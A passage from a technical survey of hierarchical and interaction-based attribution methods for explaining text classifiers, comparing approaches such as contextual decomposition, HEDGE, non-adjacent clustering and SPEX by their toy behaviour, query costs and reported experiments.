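interaction of i and j = f(x) − f(x without i) − f(x without j) + f(x without both)

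| Classifier | Full text | Without "broken" | Without "refund" | Without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Always outputs 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The interaction score is different for all three classifiers, whereas leave-one-out can't separate the last two.

The score also equals the sum of the two words' leave-one-out scores minus the score for removing both. It is positive when the words have an effect together that neither has alone, because each word's leave-one-out score then includes the same loss. It is negative when one word can make up for the removal of the other.

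Suppose a classifier gives a review containing "not bad" a probability of 0.80 for "positive". Without "not" the probability is 0.10, without "bad" it is 0.40, and without both it is 0.50. The interaction is +0.80. Another review contains both "brilliant" and "superb" and gets 0.98, which falls to 0.95 when either word is removed alone and to 0.55 when both are removed. That interaction is −0.37.

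Some methods take the absolute value to rank pairs by interaction strength. AND and OR then both score 1, so a reader can't tell whether two words depend on each other or duplicate each other. Deleting either word would change the decision only if they depend on each other.

The interaction between two words also depends on the output scale. Suppose two words each add 2 to the log-odds, and the classifier gives even odds without them. The log-odds are 4 with both words, 2 with one and 0 with neither, so the interaction is 0. The corresponding probabilities are 0.98, 0.88 and 0.50, which give an interaction of −0.28. Probability saturates near 1, which makes two independent pieces of evidence look like substitutes on that scale.

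The interaction score is also symmetric, so it can't show that "not" modifies "bad" rather than the reverse. *Asymmetric feature interaction for interpreting model predictions* (2023) raises this objection and proposes a graph with directed links between words.

### Contextual decomposition

A text of 20 words contains more than a million possible groups, too many to score or show. Hierarchical attribution selects a few by arranging the text as a tree. Single words are at the bottom, the whole text is at the top, and each group above the single words joins two smaller ones. A tree for 20 words has 39 groups, each with its own score.

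The first of these methods for neural text classifiers built on a phrase score that is computed without removing any words. The score comes from contextual decomposition, which *Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) introduced for LSTMs. This method splits every intermediate value in the network into a part that comes from the phrase alone and a part that involves any other word. The phrase's score is the part of the final output that comes from the phrase alone.

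Splitting a sum is easy, but an LSTM also multiplies values. Suppose it multiplies 0.3 + 0.2 by 0.5 + 0.4, where the first number in each sum comes from the phrase. Only 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 comes from the phrase alone. The remaining 0.30 involves other words, so it goes to the other part.

The LSTM also passes values through nonlinear functions such as tanh, where the output for a sum isn't the sum of the separate outputs. Contextual decomposition adds the inputs in every possible order and averages each one's effect on the output, as Shapley values do. If the phrase and the context each contribute 1 to the input, the output is tanh(2), or 0.96, and each gets 0.48.

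To study negation, Murdoch and colleagues take the score of a phrase such as "isn't very interesting" and subtract the scores of the negation and of the words it negates, which leaves the interaction between the two. Of the methods they compared with their own, only leave-one-out can also give a nonzero interaction. The others score a phrase by adding up the scores of its words, so nothing is left after the subtraction.

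The sign of the remainder depends on the kind of score. Contextual decomposition tries to measure what a phrase contributes on its own. By that measure, "broken" and "refund" would each get 0 under AND and the pair would get 1, so the remainder is +1. Under OR, each word and the pair would get 1, so the remainder is −1. With leave-one-out scores, the same subtraction gives −1 for AND and +1 for OR, the opposite signs from the interaction score defined above.

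### Growing phrases one word at a time

Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018), in *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions*, extended contextual decomposition to other kinds of network, including convolutional ones, and used it to build trees. Their method, agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), works from the bottom up:

1. Score every word.
2. Add the highest-ranked groups to the tree. At the start, these are single words.
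3. For each group just added, form candidates by attaching one adjacent word.
4. Rank each candidate by its score minus the score of the group it grew from.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the tree covers the whole text.

In their example, "not very good", the method first joins "very" and "good" into a strongly positive phrase. Adding "not" then turns it negative.

Singh and colleagues call the difference in step 4 an interaction score, but it also includes the added word's own contribution. If a classifier only adds up a fixed amount for each word, no words interact, yet ACD still attaches the highest-scoring neighbour first. A phrase in the tree may therefore contain two strong words that don't interact but happen to be next to each other.

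Contextual decomposition needs access to the network's internals, though each score takes only about as much computation as one query. But Singh and colleagues point out that the tree-building procedure works with any score for groups, so it could use leave-one-out on clusters and run on a black-box classifier.

### Resampling the context

Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, propose that a phrase's score should not simply be the sum of its words' scores and should not depend on the surrounding words. The second requirement comes from the definition of an interaction, since measuring the effect of combining two phrases requires knowing how much each contributes without the other.

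Leave-one-out fails this requirement. In a sentence containing "not interesting", removing "interesting" makes the text less negative, so the word gets a negative score even if the classifier treats it as praise elsewhere. Jin and colleagues show that contextual decomposition and ACD also fail it, because at some layers both use the context's values to calculate the phrase's share.

Their alternative, sampling and occlusion, removes a phrase from many versions of the text:

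1. Have a language model replace the words around the phrase with other likely words.
2. Run the classifier on this version of the text.
3. Replace the phrase itself with padding tokens and run the classifier again.
4. Record the difference, and average it over many sampled contexts.

The method resamples ten neighbouring words 20 times, with two queries per sample, so scoring one phrase takes 40 queries. Input marginalisation does nearly the reverse, using a language model to replace the word being scored while leaving its context unchanged.

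Suppose "broken" and "refund" are close together and the language model almost never proposes either word. When one word is scored, the other is usually missing, so each word scores about 0 under AND and about 1 under OR. The pair scores 1 under both rules, so subtracting both words' scores from the pair's gives about +1 for AND and about −1 for OR.

If a third sufficient word lies outside the resampled window, it keeps the output at 1 and every score falls to zero. Jin and colleagues anticipate this problem in long texts and suggest Shapley values instead of simple removal.

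Resampling also makes the explanation partly global, as Jin and colleagues acknowledge, because the score reflects how the classifier treats a phrase across many contexts. The score is therefore useful for learning how the classifier combines "not" with "interesting", but less suitable for finding which words a particular decision depended on.

### Splitting the text from the top

*Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* introduces HEDGE, which starts with the whole text and divides it into smaller spans. At each step, HEDGE calculates the interaction between the two parts that each possible split would create, and splits where the interaction is lowest. Dividing a 20-word text into single words takes 19 splits.

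HEDGE calculates the interaction from the same four terms as before, but uses fragments of the text. It does this with each subset of the neighbouring spans present, replacing the remaining words with padding tokens, and takes a weighted average of the results. With two neighbours, the weight is 1/3 when neither is present, 1/3 when both are, and 1/6 for each case with only one. Each of these four cases needs four outputs, so each possible split uses 16.

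Averaging over all subsets of the text would require an exponential number of queries. HEDGE avoids this by assuming that words interact mainly with their neighbours.

HEDGE keeps the sign of the interaction, which affects the order of the splits. Under AND, separating "broken" from "refund" has an interaction of +1, so HEDGE keeps the two words together as long as possible. Under OR, separating them has an interaction of −1, lower than the 0 for a split that keeps them together. HEDGE therefore separates them at the first step, although the effect of each word on the classifier depends entirely on whether the other is present.

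HEDGE scores a span by running the classifier on that span alone and subtracting the highest probability among the other labels from the probability of the predicted label. If the classifier gives "waste of good" 0.85 for "negative" and 0.15 for "positive", the span scores 0.70. This measures whether the span is enough to support the label by itself, whereas leave-one-out measures whether the rest of the text still supports the label when the span is removed.

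The paper argues that splitting works better than merging. A bottom-up method starts with many small pieces, so its early interaction scores contain larger errors, and later merges build on those scores. The appendix illustrates this with a single sentence, in which merging connects "waste" and "good" only at the last step.

### Merging any two clusters

ACD and HEDGE can only form unbroken stretches of text. Ju and colleagues drop this restriction, which they call the connecting rule:

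1. Start with each word as its own cluster.
2. Calculate the interaction between every pair of clusters, wherever they are in the text.
3. Merge the pair with the strongest interaction.
4. Calculate an attribution score for the new cluster.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until one cluster contains the whole text.

Their interaction score works with any attribution method. Let A(cᵢ) be the score of cluster cᵢ, and let A(cᵢ | cⱼ removed) be its score once cⱼ is gone. The interaction is the influence of each cluster on the other's score:

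φᵢⱼ = |A(cᵢ) − A(cᵢ | cⱼ removed)| + |A(cⱼ) − A(cⱼ | cᵢ removed)|

The second term in the 2022 preprint has a misprint, cᵢ instead of cⱼ, which makes it compare a cluster's score with its score after its own removal. The derivation in the appendix and the published version of the paper, *A Hierarchical Explanation Generation Method Based on Feature Interaction Detection* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), both use cⱼ.

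With leave-one-out as the attribution method, the two scores of cᵢ are

A(cᵢ) = f(x) − f(x without cᵢ)

A(cᵢ | cⱼ removed) = f(x without cⱼ) − f(x without both)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the four-term interaction score. Swapping i and j doesn't change this score, so φᵢⱼ is twice the score's absolute value. The factor of two doesn't affect which pair merges first.

Ju and colleagues take the absolute value because a signed score would overlook clusters that reduce each other's scores, as under OR. This is a good reason to use it when choosing which clusters to merge, but the sign is still useful to the reader, who can recover it from the finished tree. The signed interaction is the sum of two clusters' scores minus the score of the cluster they form, which is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 for the OR pair.

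Because the method compares clusters two at a time, it can miss larger groups. Suppose any one of "broken", "refund" and "late" is enough for an output of 1. Removing any two leaves the third, so the interaction of every pair is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0, which gives no reason to merge these words before any others. The interaction with the third word becomes nonzero only if the other two end up in the same cluster for some other reason.

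Scoring the large clusters near the top of a tree also damages the text, because it removes half the words or more. These scores, like LIME's, therefore depend on how the classifier responds to fragments.

### The dispute over adjacent words

One argument for requiring adjacent words is that people read in order, so a phrase such as "waste of good" is easier to interpret than three words from different parts of a text. Adjacent clusters also fit into an ordinary tree diagram. Ju and colleagues can't draw their clusters that way, so they print one row per merge, showing only the new cluster and its score.

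The other argument is that distant words rarely interact. HEDGE uses this assumption to limit its computation, and Jin and colleagues found that their scores eventually stopped improving as they resampled a wider context.

Ju and colleagues object that grouping only neighbouring words doesn't match how models such as BERT work, because attention relates every word to every other word in parallel. In their main example, the first sentence mentions an available buffet, the second says that a place "has a buffet", and the classifier predicts that the second follows from the first. Ju and colleagues regard "has a ... available" as the key combination, but a method restricted to adjacent words can't isolate it, because it can only join the two parts in a cluster that includes everything between them.

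They make the same point about the review of the band, where six words separate "courage" from "is inspiring". Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PE*, give another example, "Even in moments of sorrow, certain memories can evoke happiness", in which "Even" and "sorrow" belong together but aren't adjacent. This example is less convincing, since "Even in moments of sorrow" is a short, readable phrase that contains both words. The case against requiring adjacency is strongest for tasks that compare two texts, where matching words are almost never next to each other.

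Attention allows a model to connect distant words, but the model may not have done so for a particular prediction. An unrestricted search is the better way to find out, because it can still merge neighbours when they interact most. However, it also compares more pairs, which gives it more chances to be wrong. A 20-word text has 190 pairs of words, of which only 19 are adjacent. If the classifier responds oddly to some texts with two gaps, the strongest of 190 interactions is more likely to be an artefact than the strongest of 19.

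The preprint says that all existing hierarchical methods follow the connecting rule, but *Can I trust you more?* considers interactions between any words. The published version cites that paper and says only that existing work tends to use continuous text.

### The cost of building a tree

For a 20-word text, the first step of Ju and colleagues' method compares 190 pairs. After each merge, only the pairs that include the new cluster need new scores, which adds 18 + 17 + … + 1 = 171 pairs. The total is 361 for this text and (n − 1)² for a text of n words.

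Each interaction score uses four outputs. If the program stores its results, it already has three of them and only needs to query the text without both clusters. The 361 interaction scores therefore take 361 queries, and the original text and the 20 single deletions bring the total to 382. A program that stored only the output for the full text would need 1,083 queries for the interaction scores alone.

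Using LIME inside the loop takes much more computation if every interaction score needs a new sample, according to the preprint. In that case, the score of one cluster with another removed is a LIME explanation of a different text. Even one run of 2,000 copies per interaction score would take 722,000 queries.

| Computation for a 20-word text | Queries |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, single words | 21 |
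| Leave-one-out tree, adjacent clusters only | at most 75 |
| Leave-one-out tree, any clusters | 382 |
| LIME, single words, 2,000 copies | 2,000 |
| LIME tree, new sample for each interaction | 722,000 |

The published version avoids this by reusing one set of 2,000 copies. To find the other clusters' scores with cluster g removed, it refits the surrogate on the copies that lack g. This requires more linear fits but no more queries. It also prevents differences between random samples from being mistaken for interactions. However, each refit is noisier because it uses only about half the copies.

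Ju and colleagues also limit the LIME tree to ten levels. They warn that its scores can't be compared between levels, because each level has its own linear fit. Leave-one-out scores can be compared between levels, since each is a drop from the same f(x).

Even the leave-one-out tree needs many queries for long texts, because the number grows with the square of the length. A film review of 230 words would take about 53,000 queries, compared with 231 to score its words individually.

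PE is designed to build trees of non-adjacent clusters faster. It trains two projections of the classifier's word vectors, one for meaning and one for grammar, and combines distances in both projections with leave-one-out scores to decide what to merge. Chen and colleagues report that PE takes 2.2 seconds per tree on Yelp reviews, compared with 16.2 for Ju and colleagues' leave-one-out version, 20.4 for their LIME version and 70.3 for HEDGE.

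PE is faster, but it builds the tree by favouring pairs whose joint removal lowers the output most, so two important words can merge even if they don't interact. The PE paper also presents the leave-one-out score as an estimate of the Shapley value, but under OR the leave-one-out score is 0 and the Shapley value is 1/2. PE needs the classifier's internal vectors, so it can't explain a model that returns only probabilities.

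## Experiments on word clusters

Ju and colleagues tested their trees of non-adjacent clusters on BERT, using the SST-2 development set and 1,000 MNLI items. They removed the top-scored 10% or 20% of the words in each text, either by deleting them or by putting padding tokens in their place, and measured AOPC at each share separately. The table gives the average AOPC over both datasets, both shares and both removal methods, in percentage points:

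| Method | 2022 preprint | 2023 published version |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 52.5 | 52.5 |
| LIME | 56.2 | 62.5 |
| ACD | 47.9 | 47.9 |
| HEDGE | 54.7 | 54.7 |
| Non-adjacent clusters, leave-one-out | 62.8 | 63.6 |
| Non-adjacent clusters, LIME | – | 68.5 |

The preprint describes one system built on leave-one-out and another built on LIME, but its table has a single row for both. That row almost certainly describes the leave-one-out system. According to the preprint's limitations section, LIME takes too much computation for this purpose. The published version, in the Findings of ACL 2023, has a row for each system. The eight figures behind the preprint's 62.8 are all within 2.6 points of the published leave-one-out row, but differ from the LIME row by up to 12.5 points.

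The published version also gives plain LIME a much higher score, which cuts the leave-one-out tree's lead over LIME from 6.6 points to 1.1. The tree wins all four comparisons on SST-2 but only one of the four on MNLI.

LIME's 6.3-point rise probably comes from a change in how Ju and colleagues evaluated it. The LIME tree's scores aren't comparable between levels, so they tested each level separately and kept the best result. To be fair to plain LIME, they ran it ten times and kept its best result too. Choosing the best run for a whole dataset would barely raise an average over hundreds of texts, so they probably chose the best run for each text. If so, most of the rise comes from using ten times as many queries and keeping only the best result.

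### From cluster scores to a ranking of words

A deletion test needs a ranking of words, so the preprint gives each word an equal share of its cluster's score. If "courage", "is" and "inspiring" form a cluster with a score of 0.60, each counts as 0.20 and ranks above a single word with 0.15. After using a cluster, the test skips any larger cluster that contains it. If a cluster has more words than the test still has to remove, the test picks individual words by their own scores. The test therefore removes the same number of words for every method.

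Clusters can help this ranking when words are redundant. Under the OR rule, "broken" and "refund" each have a leave-one-out score of 0, so their scores give no reason to remove them. Their cluster scores 1, which gives each word 0.5, and the test removes both. Under the AND rule, each word already scores 1 and removing either is enough, so the cluster doesn't improve the ranking.

The published version removes whole clusters, from the highest score to the lowest, without dividing the scores. It skips any cluster that contains too many words.

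### Random and adjacent merging

Ju and colleagues compared the leave-one-out tree with two variants. One merges clusters at random, which shows how much a method gains just from having more scores to choose from. On MNLI, it was hardly better than single-word scores. On SST-2, it was slightly better, perhaps because random clusters in short sentences are more likely to contain a meaningful combination.

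The other variant merges only adjacent clusters but picks the pair with the strongest interaction. It beat both random merging and single-word scores, so choosing clusters by their interactions helps even when only adjacent clusters can merge. The unrestricted tree did better than this variant on both datasets. Ju and colleagues plot these results but don't give the numbers.

They conclude that requiring the words in a cluster to be adjacent makes explanations worse. But removing the requirement also enlarges the search, from 19 possible first merges to 190 in a 20-word text. To separate the effect of distance from the effect of a larger search, one could compare the adjacent variant with one that considers 19 random pairs from anywhere in the text.

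### Clusters graded on their own removal effects

The leave-one-out tree chooses clusters by removing words, and the test evaluates them the same way. For a 20-word sentence, the 10% test removes two words. If the highest-scoring cluster that fits is a pair, its score is the fall in probability when padding tokens replace both words. The padding version of the test measures this same fall, so its result is a number that the method has already computed and selected for being high.

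An exhaustive search would do at least as well on this test without any tree. Trying all 190 pairs takes 191 queries, half as many as the tree's 382, and is certain to find the pair whose removal lowers the probability most. A high AOPC therefore shows that the tree finds combinations whose removal lowers the probability, but not that the order of the merges reflects how BERT combines words.

This overlap doesn't explain the whole gain. The leave-one-out tree beat plain leave-one-out by about 12 points when the test used padding, as the method does, and by about 10 points when the test deleted words. Ju and colleagues acknowledge that AOPC tends to favour methods that erase words. They ran no human evaluation because they thought a reliable one would have to be very large.

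Recomputing leave-one-out scores after each removal, as Madsen and colleagues did, might achieve much of the same gain with fewer queries. This method also handles many redundant words, and removing four words from a 20-word text takes 75 queries. Ju and colleagues didn't include this comparison, so their results don't show whether the tree improves on it enough to justify 382 queries.

Extra queries are less likely to explain the tree's higher score with LIME. The tree reused one set of 2,000 copies and still scored 6.0 points higher than ten runs of plain LIME, which used 20,000. However, the ten levels of a tree may differ more from each other than ten runs of LIME do, and keeping the best of ten results helps more when the results vary more. A LIME tree with random merges would test this, but the ablation covers only leave-one-out.

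### The HEDGE experiments

*Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* reports deletion tests on three classifiers. These tests use only the single-word scores at the bottom of HEDGE's tree, so the results say nothing about the clusters. The table shows the fall in probability after deleting the top-scored 20% of words:

| Method | SST-2: LSTM | SST-2: CNN | SST-2: BERT | IMDB: LSTM | IMDB: CNN | IMDB: BERT |
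|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.441 | 0.434 | 0.464 | 0.630 | 0.598 | 0.335 |
| LIME | 0.444 | 0.473 | 0.134 | 0.764 | 0.691 | 0.060 |
| HEDGE | 0.458 | 0.494 | 0.479 | 0.783 | 0.719 | 0.411 |

HEDGE ranks first in every column, although leave-one-out did better when the test deleted fewer words. On SST-2 with BERT, HEDGE leads leave-one-out by only 1.5 percentage points. Ju and colleagues found a similarly small lead, 2.2 points on average.

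The two papers report very different results for LIME. Deleting the 20% of words that LIME ranked highest on SST-2 lowered BERT's probability by 13 points in the HEDGE experiments, but by 50 points in Ju and colleagues' preprint and 56 in the published version. The HEDGE paper concludes that LIME can't fully explain BERT. A problem with the HEDGE set-up seems more likely, because LIME did well on the same kind of classifier and dataset in the other experiments.

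The HEDGE paper introduces a cohesion score to test clusters. The score is the average fall in probability over 100 shuffles, each of which puts the words of the highest-scoring span back into the text at random positions. With the LSTM, HEDGE scored 0.020 on SST-2 and 0.050 on IMDB, compared with 0.015 and 0.038 for ACD. With BERT, HEDGE scored 0.124 on SST-2 and 0.103 on IMDB.

The cohesion score measures sensitivity to word order, which isn't the same as interaction. For a classifier that follows the AND rule, "broken" and "refund" would have a cohesion score of 0 because moving the words doesn't change the output, even though neither word has any effect without the other.

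The paper also includes a test with nine crowd workers and 100 IMDB reviews. The workers saw the highest-scoring word or phrase from each explanation, limited to five words, and either guessed whether the LSTM had predicted "positive" or "negative" or answered that they couldn't tell. Their guesses matched the prediction 89% of the time with HEDGE, 85% with LIME, 82% with leave-one-out and 68% with ACD.

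The gap between HEDGE and LIME is four reviews, too few to rank them. HEDGE could also show a phrase where LIME and leave-one-out showed a single word, and a phrase gives the reader more information. But showing phrases isn't enough to do well, since ACD could show them too and did much worse.

### Phrase scores and human ratings

Jin and colleagues compared phrase scores with human judgment instead of deleting words. SST-2 comes with sentiment ratings for the phrases in each sentence, and they measured how well each method's scores correlated with these ratings. "Occlusion" here is leave-one-out with padding tokens:

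| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Phrase alone | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| ACD | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Sampling and occlusion | 0.66 | 0.56 |

Sampling and occlusion improves greatly on plain occlusion for BERT and slightly for the LSTM. Both methods score the same phrases, so the improvement comes from averaging over different contexts, not from grouping words. This averaging takes 40 queries per phrase, whereas plain occlusion takes one, plus a single query for the full text. The correlation rose as Jin and colleagues drew more samples. The extra queries alone don't explain the improvement, because replacing the context with sampled words worked much better than replacing it with padding.

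The test also suits the method. A human rating describes the sentiment of the phrase itself, while leave-one-out measures how removing the phrase changes the prediction for one sentence.

The "phrase alone" method runs the classifier on the phrase without its context. To show how this can fail, Jin and colleagues trained an LSTM on ordinary texts plus isolated words with reversed labels. The network was as accurate as before on the original task, but the correlation for "phrase alone" fell to 0.09, while the correlation for sampling and occlusion stayed above 0.55. HEDGE scores phrases in much the same way as "phrase alone", so it has the same weakness.

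Jin and colleagues also asked people to rank four explanations of BERT's predictions by how much each made them trust the model. Sampling and occlusion ranked significantly higher than ACD (p < 0.05) and a gradient-based method (p < 0.001), but these rankings don't measure how faithful the explanations are to the model.

All three groups found that ACD does badly. It had the lowest AOPC in Ju and colleagues' tests, did worse than leave-one-out with the human judges in the HEDGE experiment, and correlated less with human ratings than plain occlusion did. The groups don't confirm each other's rankings of the newer methods, because none of them compared non-adjacent clusters, HEDGE, and sampling and occlusion in the same test.

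### Scoring sentences before words

Grouping words can also reduce the number of queries. MExGen (Paes and colleagues, 2024), a method for models that generate text, scores sentences first, then phrases and words. Kang, Butler and colleagues point out in *SPEX* (2025) that such methods don't measure interactions.

Suppose a document has 50 sentences of 20 words each. Leave-one-out needs 1,001 queries to score every word. Scoring the sentences first, and then only the words in the three highest-scoring sentences, takes 111. But if two sentences are each enough for the prediction, removing either one changes little, so both score about zero and the method skips their words.

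Separate scores for sentences and words can also contradict each other. For example, the highest-scoring word may be in a low-scoring sentence. *Explaining Black-box Model Predictions via Two-level Nested Feature Attributions with Consistency Property* (Yoshikawa, Kimura and colleagues, 2024) prevents this by fitting two LIME surrogates together, one for sentences and one for words, and requiring each sentence's score to equal the sum of its words' scores. Copies with missing words therefore also help to estimate the sentence scores, and copies with missing sentences help to estimate the word scores.

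The experiment tested the joint method on 1,000 Amazon reviews with a BERT classifier that was 94.7% accurate. In a deletion test, its word scores did better than those from separate LIME fits at every number of copies tested. With five copies for sentences, its sentence scores did better than those of all the other methods only when it had at least 200 copies for words. With 50 copies for sentences, adding more copies for words made no difference to them.

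The main benefit is therefore that the method needs fewer queries. In a similar experiment on images, Yoshikawa and colleagues used 50 copies instead of 100 to match the deletion score of the next-best methods.

Forcing word scores to add up to their sentence's score can also distort them. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 only when three words, all in one sentence, are present. In copies of the text with half the words removed at random, each of the three words scores about 0.25, for a total of 0.75. Removing the whole sentence lowers the output by 1, so the joint fit has to compromise between the two totals. Yoshikawa and colleagues recognise that the scores may get worse when the two levels don't naturally agree, and suggest monitoring how well each surrogate fits.

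### SPEX

SPEX adds groups of words to the surrogate, and works on texts of about 1,000 words. Let sᵢ be +1 if word i is present and −1 if it is missing. The two toy rules then become

AND = ¼ (1 + s₁ + s₂ + s₁s₂)

OR = ¼ (3 + s₁ + s₂ − s₁s₂)

The single-word terms are identical, and only the sign of the last term shows whether the words need each other or duplicate each other.

A 100-word text has about 79 million groups of up to five words, so SPEX can't test them all. It assumes that only a few groups matter and uses an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages from noisy signals, to choose which words to remove in each test. It then uses the changes in the model's output to identify the groups that caused them.

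Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews with DistilBERT, using 20 reviews for each range of lengths. They drew 10,000 new random masks per review and measured how well each surrogate predicted the classifier's outputs, as R². Every method had the same number of copies to learn from:

| Words in the review | Copies | LIME | All pairs | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 16,128–21,504 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
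| 32–63 | 21,504–27,648 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 128–255 | 31,488–35,328 | 0.63 | – | 0.82 |
| 512–1,013 | 39,168–43,008 | 0.61 | – | 0.73 |

The "all pairs" surrogate has a term for every pair of words. Kang and colleagues could compute it only for shorter texts, where it achieves most of SPEX's gain. The perfect score in the first row is less impressive than it looks, because a text of up to 14 words has fewer possible masks than the number of copies used.

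This is the clearest evidence that grouping itself helps, since LIME had just as many queries. LIME's weighting doesn't explain the gap either, because an unweighted linear fit scored within 0.01 of LIME on these reviews. But the test masks remove about half of the words on average, so the results show that SPEX better predicts the classifier's behaviour on fragments, which isn't necessarily what someone wants to know about a complete review.

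Kang and colleagues also applied SPEX to HotpotQA, where people have marked the sentences needed to answer each question. SPEX's ten strongest groups contained a larger share of marked sentences than those of two other interaction methods, at every number of copies tested. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) questions this comparison because the human annotations don't record which sentences belong together. Agreement with them can show that SPEX found relevant sentences, but not that it combined them correctly.

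### ProxySPEX

SPEX makes tens of thousands of queries, which takes a lot of compute on a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses about a tenth as many, with a different surrogate. It fits a series of small decision trees to the model's outputs, each correcting the errors of the previous ones, and then extracts the important groups from the trees.

This works because large important groups usually contain smaller important groups. In a sample of film reviews and captioned images, more than 80% of the groups formed by removing one word (or image patch) from an important group were also important. The AND and OR rules have this structure, since both include single-word terms. A rule that outputs 1 when both words are present or both are missing doesn't. Butler and colleagues found in simulations that their trees do worse on such functions.

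The experiments also varied the number of copies, which helps to separate the effect of grouping from that of extra queries. For a 256-word review, the budgets ranged from 4,096 to 16,384 copies. The single-word surrogate, fitted with the lasso, soon stopped improving, while ProxySPEX kept improving and its lead grew. SPEX caught up with the single-word surrogate only at the larger budgets. Beyond a certain point, then, more queries barely improve single-word scores, but a method that searches for groups can do worse than single-word scores if it has too few queries.

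ProxySPEX also did better when Butler and colleagues removed the words or sentences that each method ranked as most influential. With the largest budget, removing ProxySPEX's selections changed the output over 20% more than removing those of the single-word surrogate. SPEX beat the single-word surrogate in this test only on film reviews.
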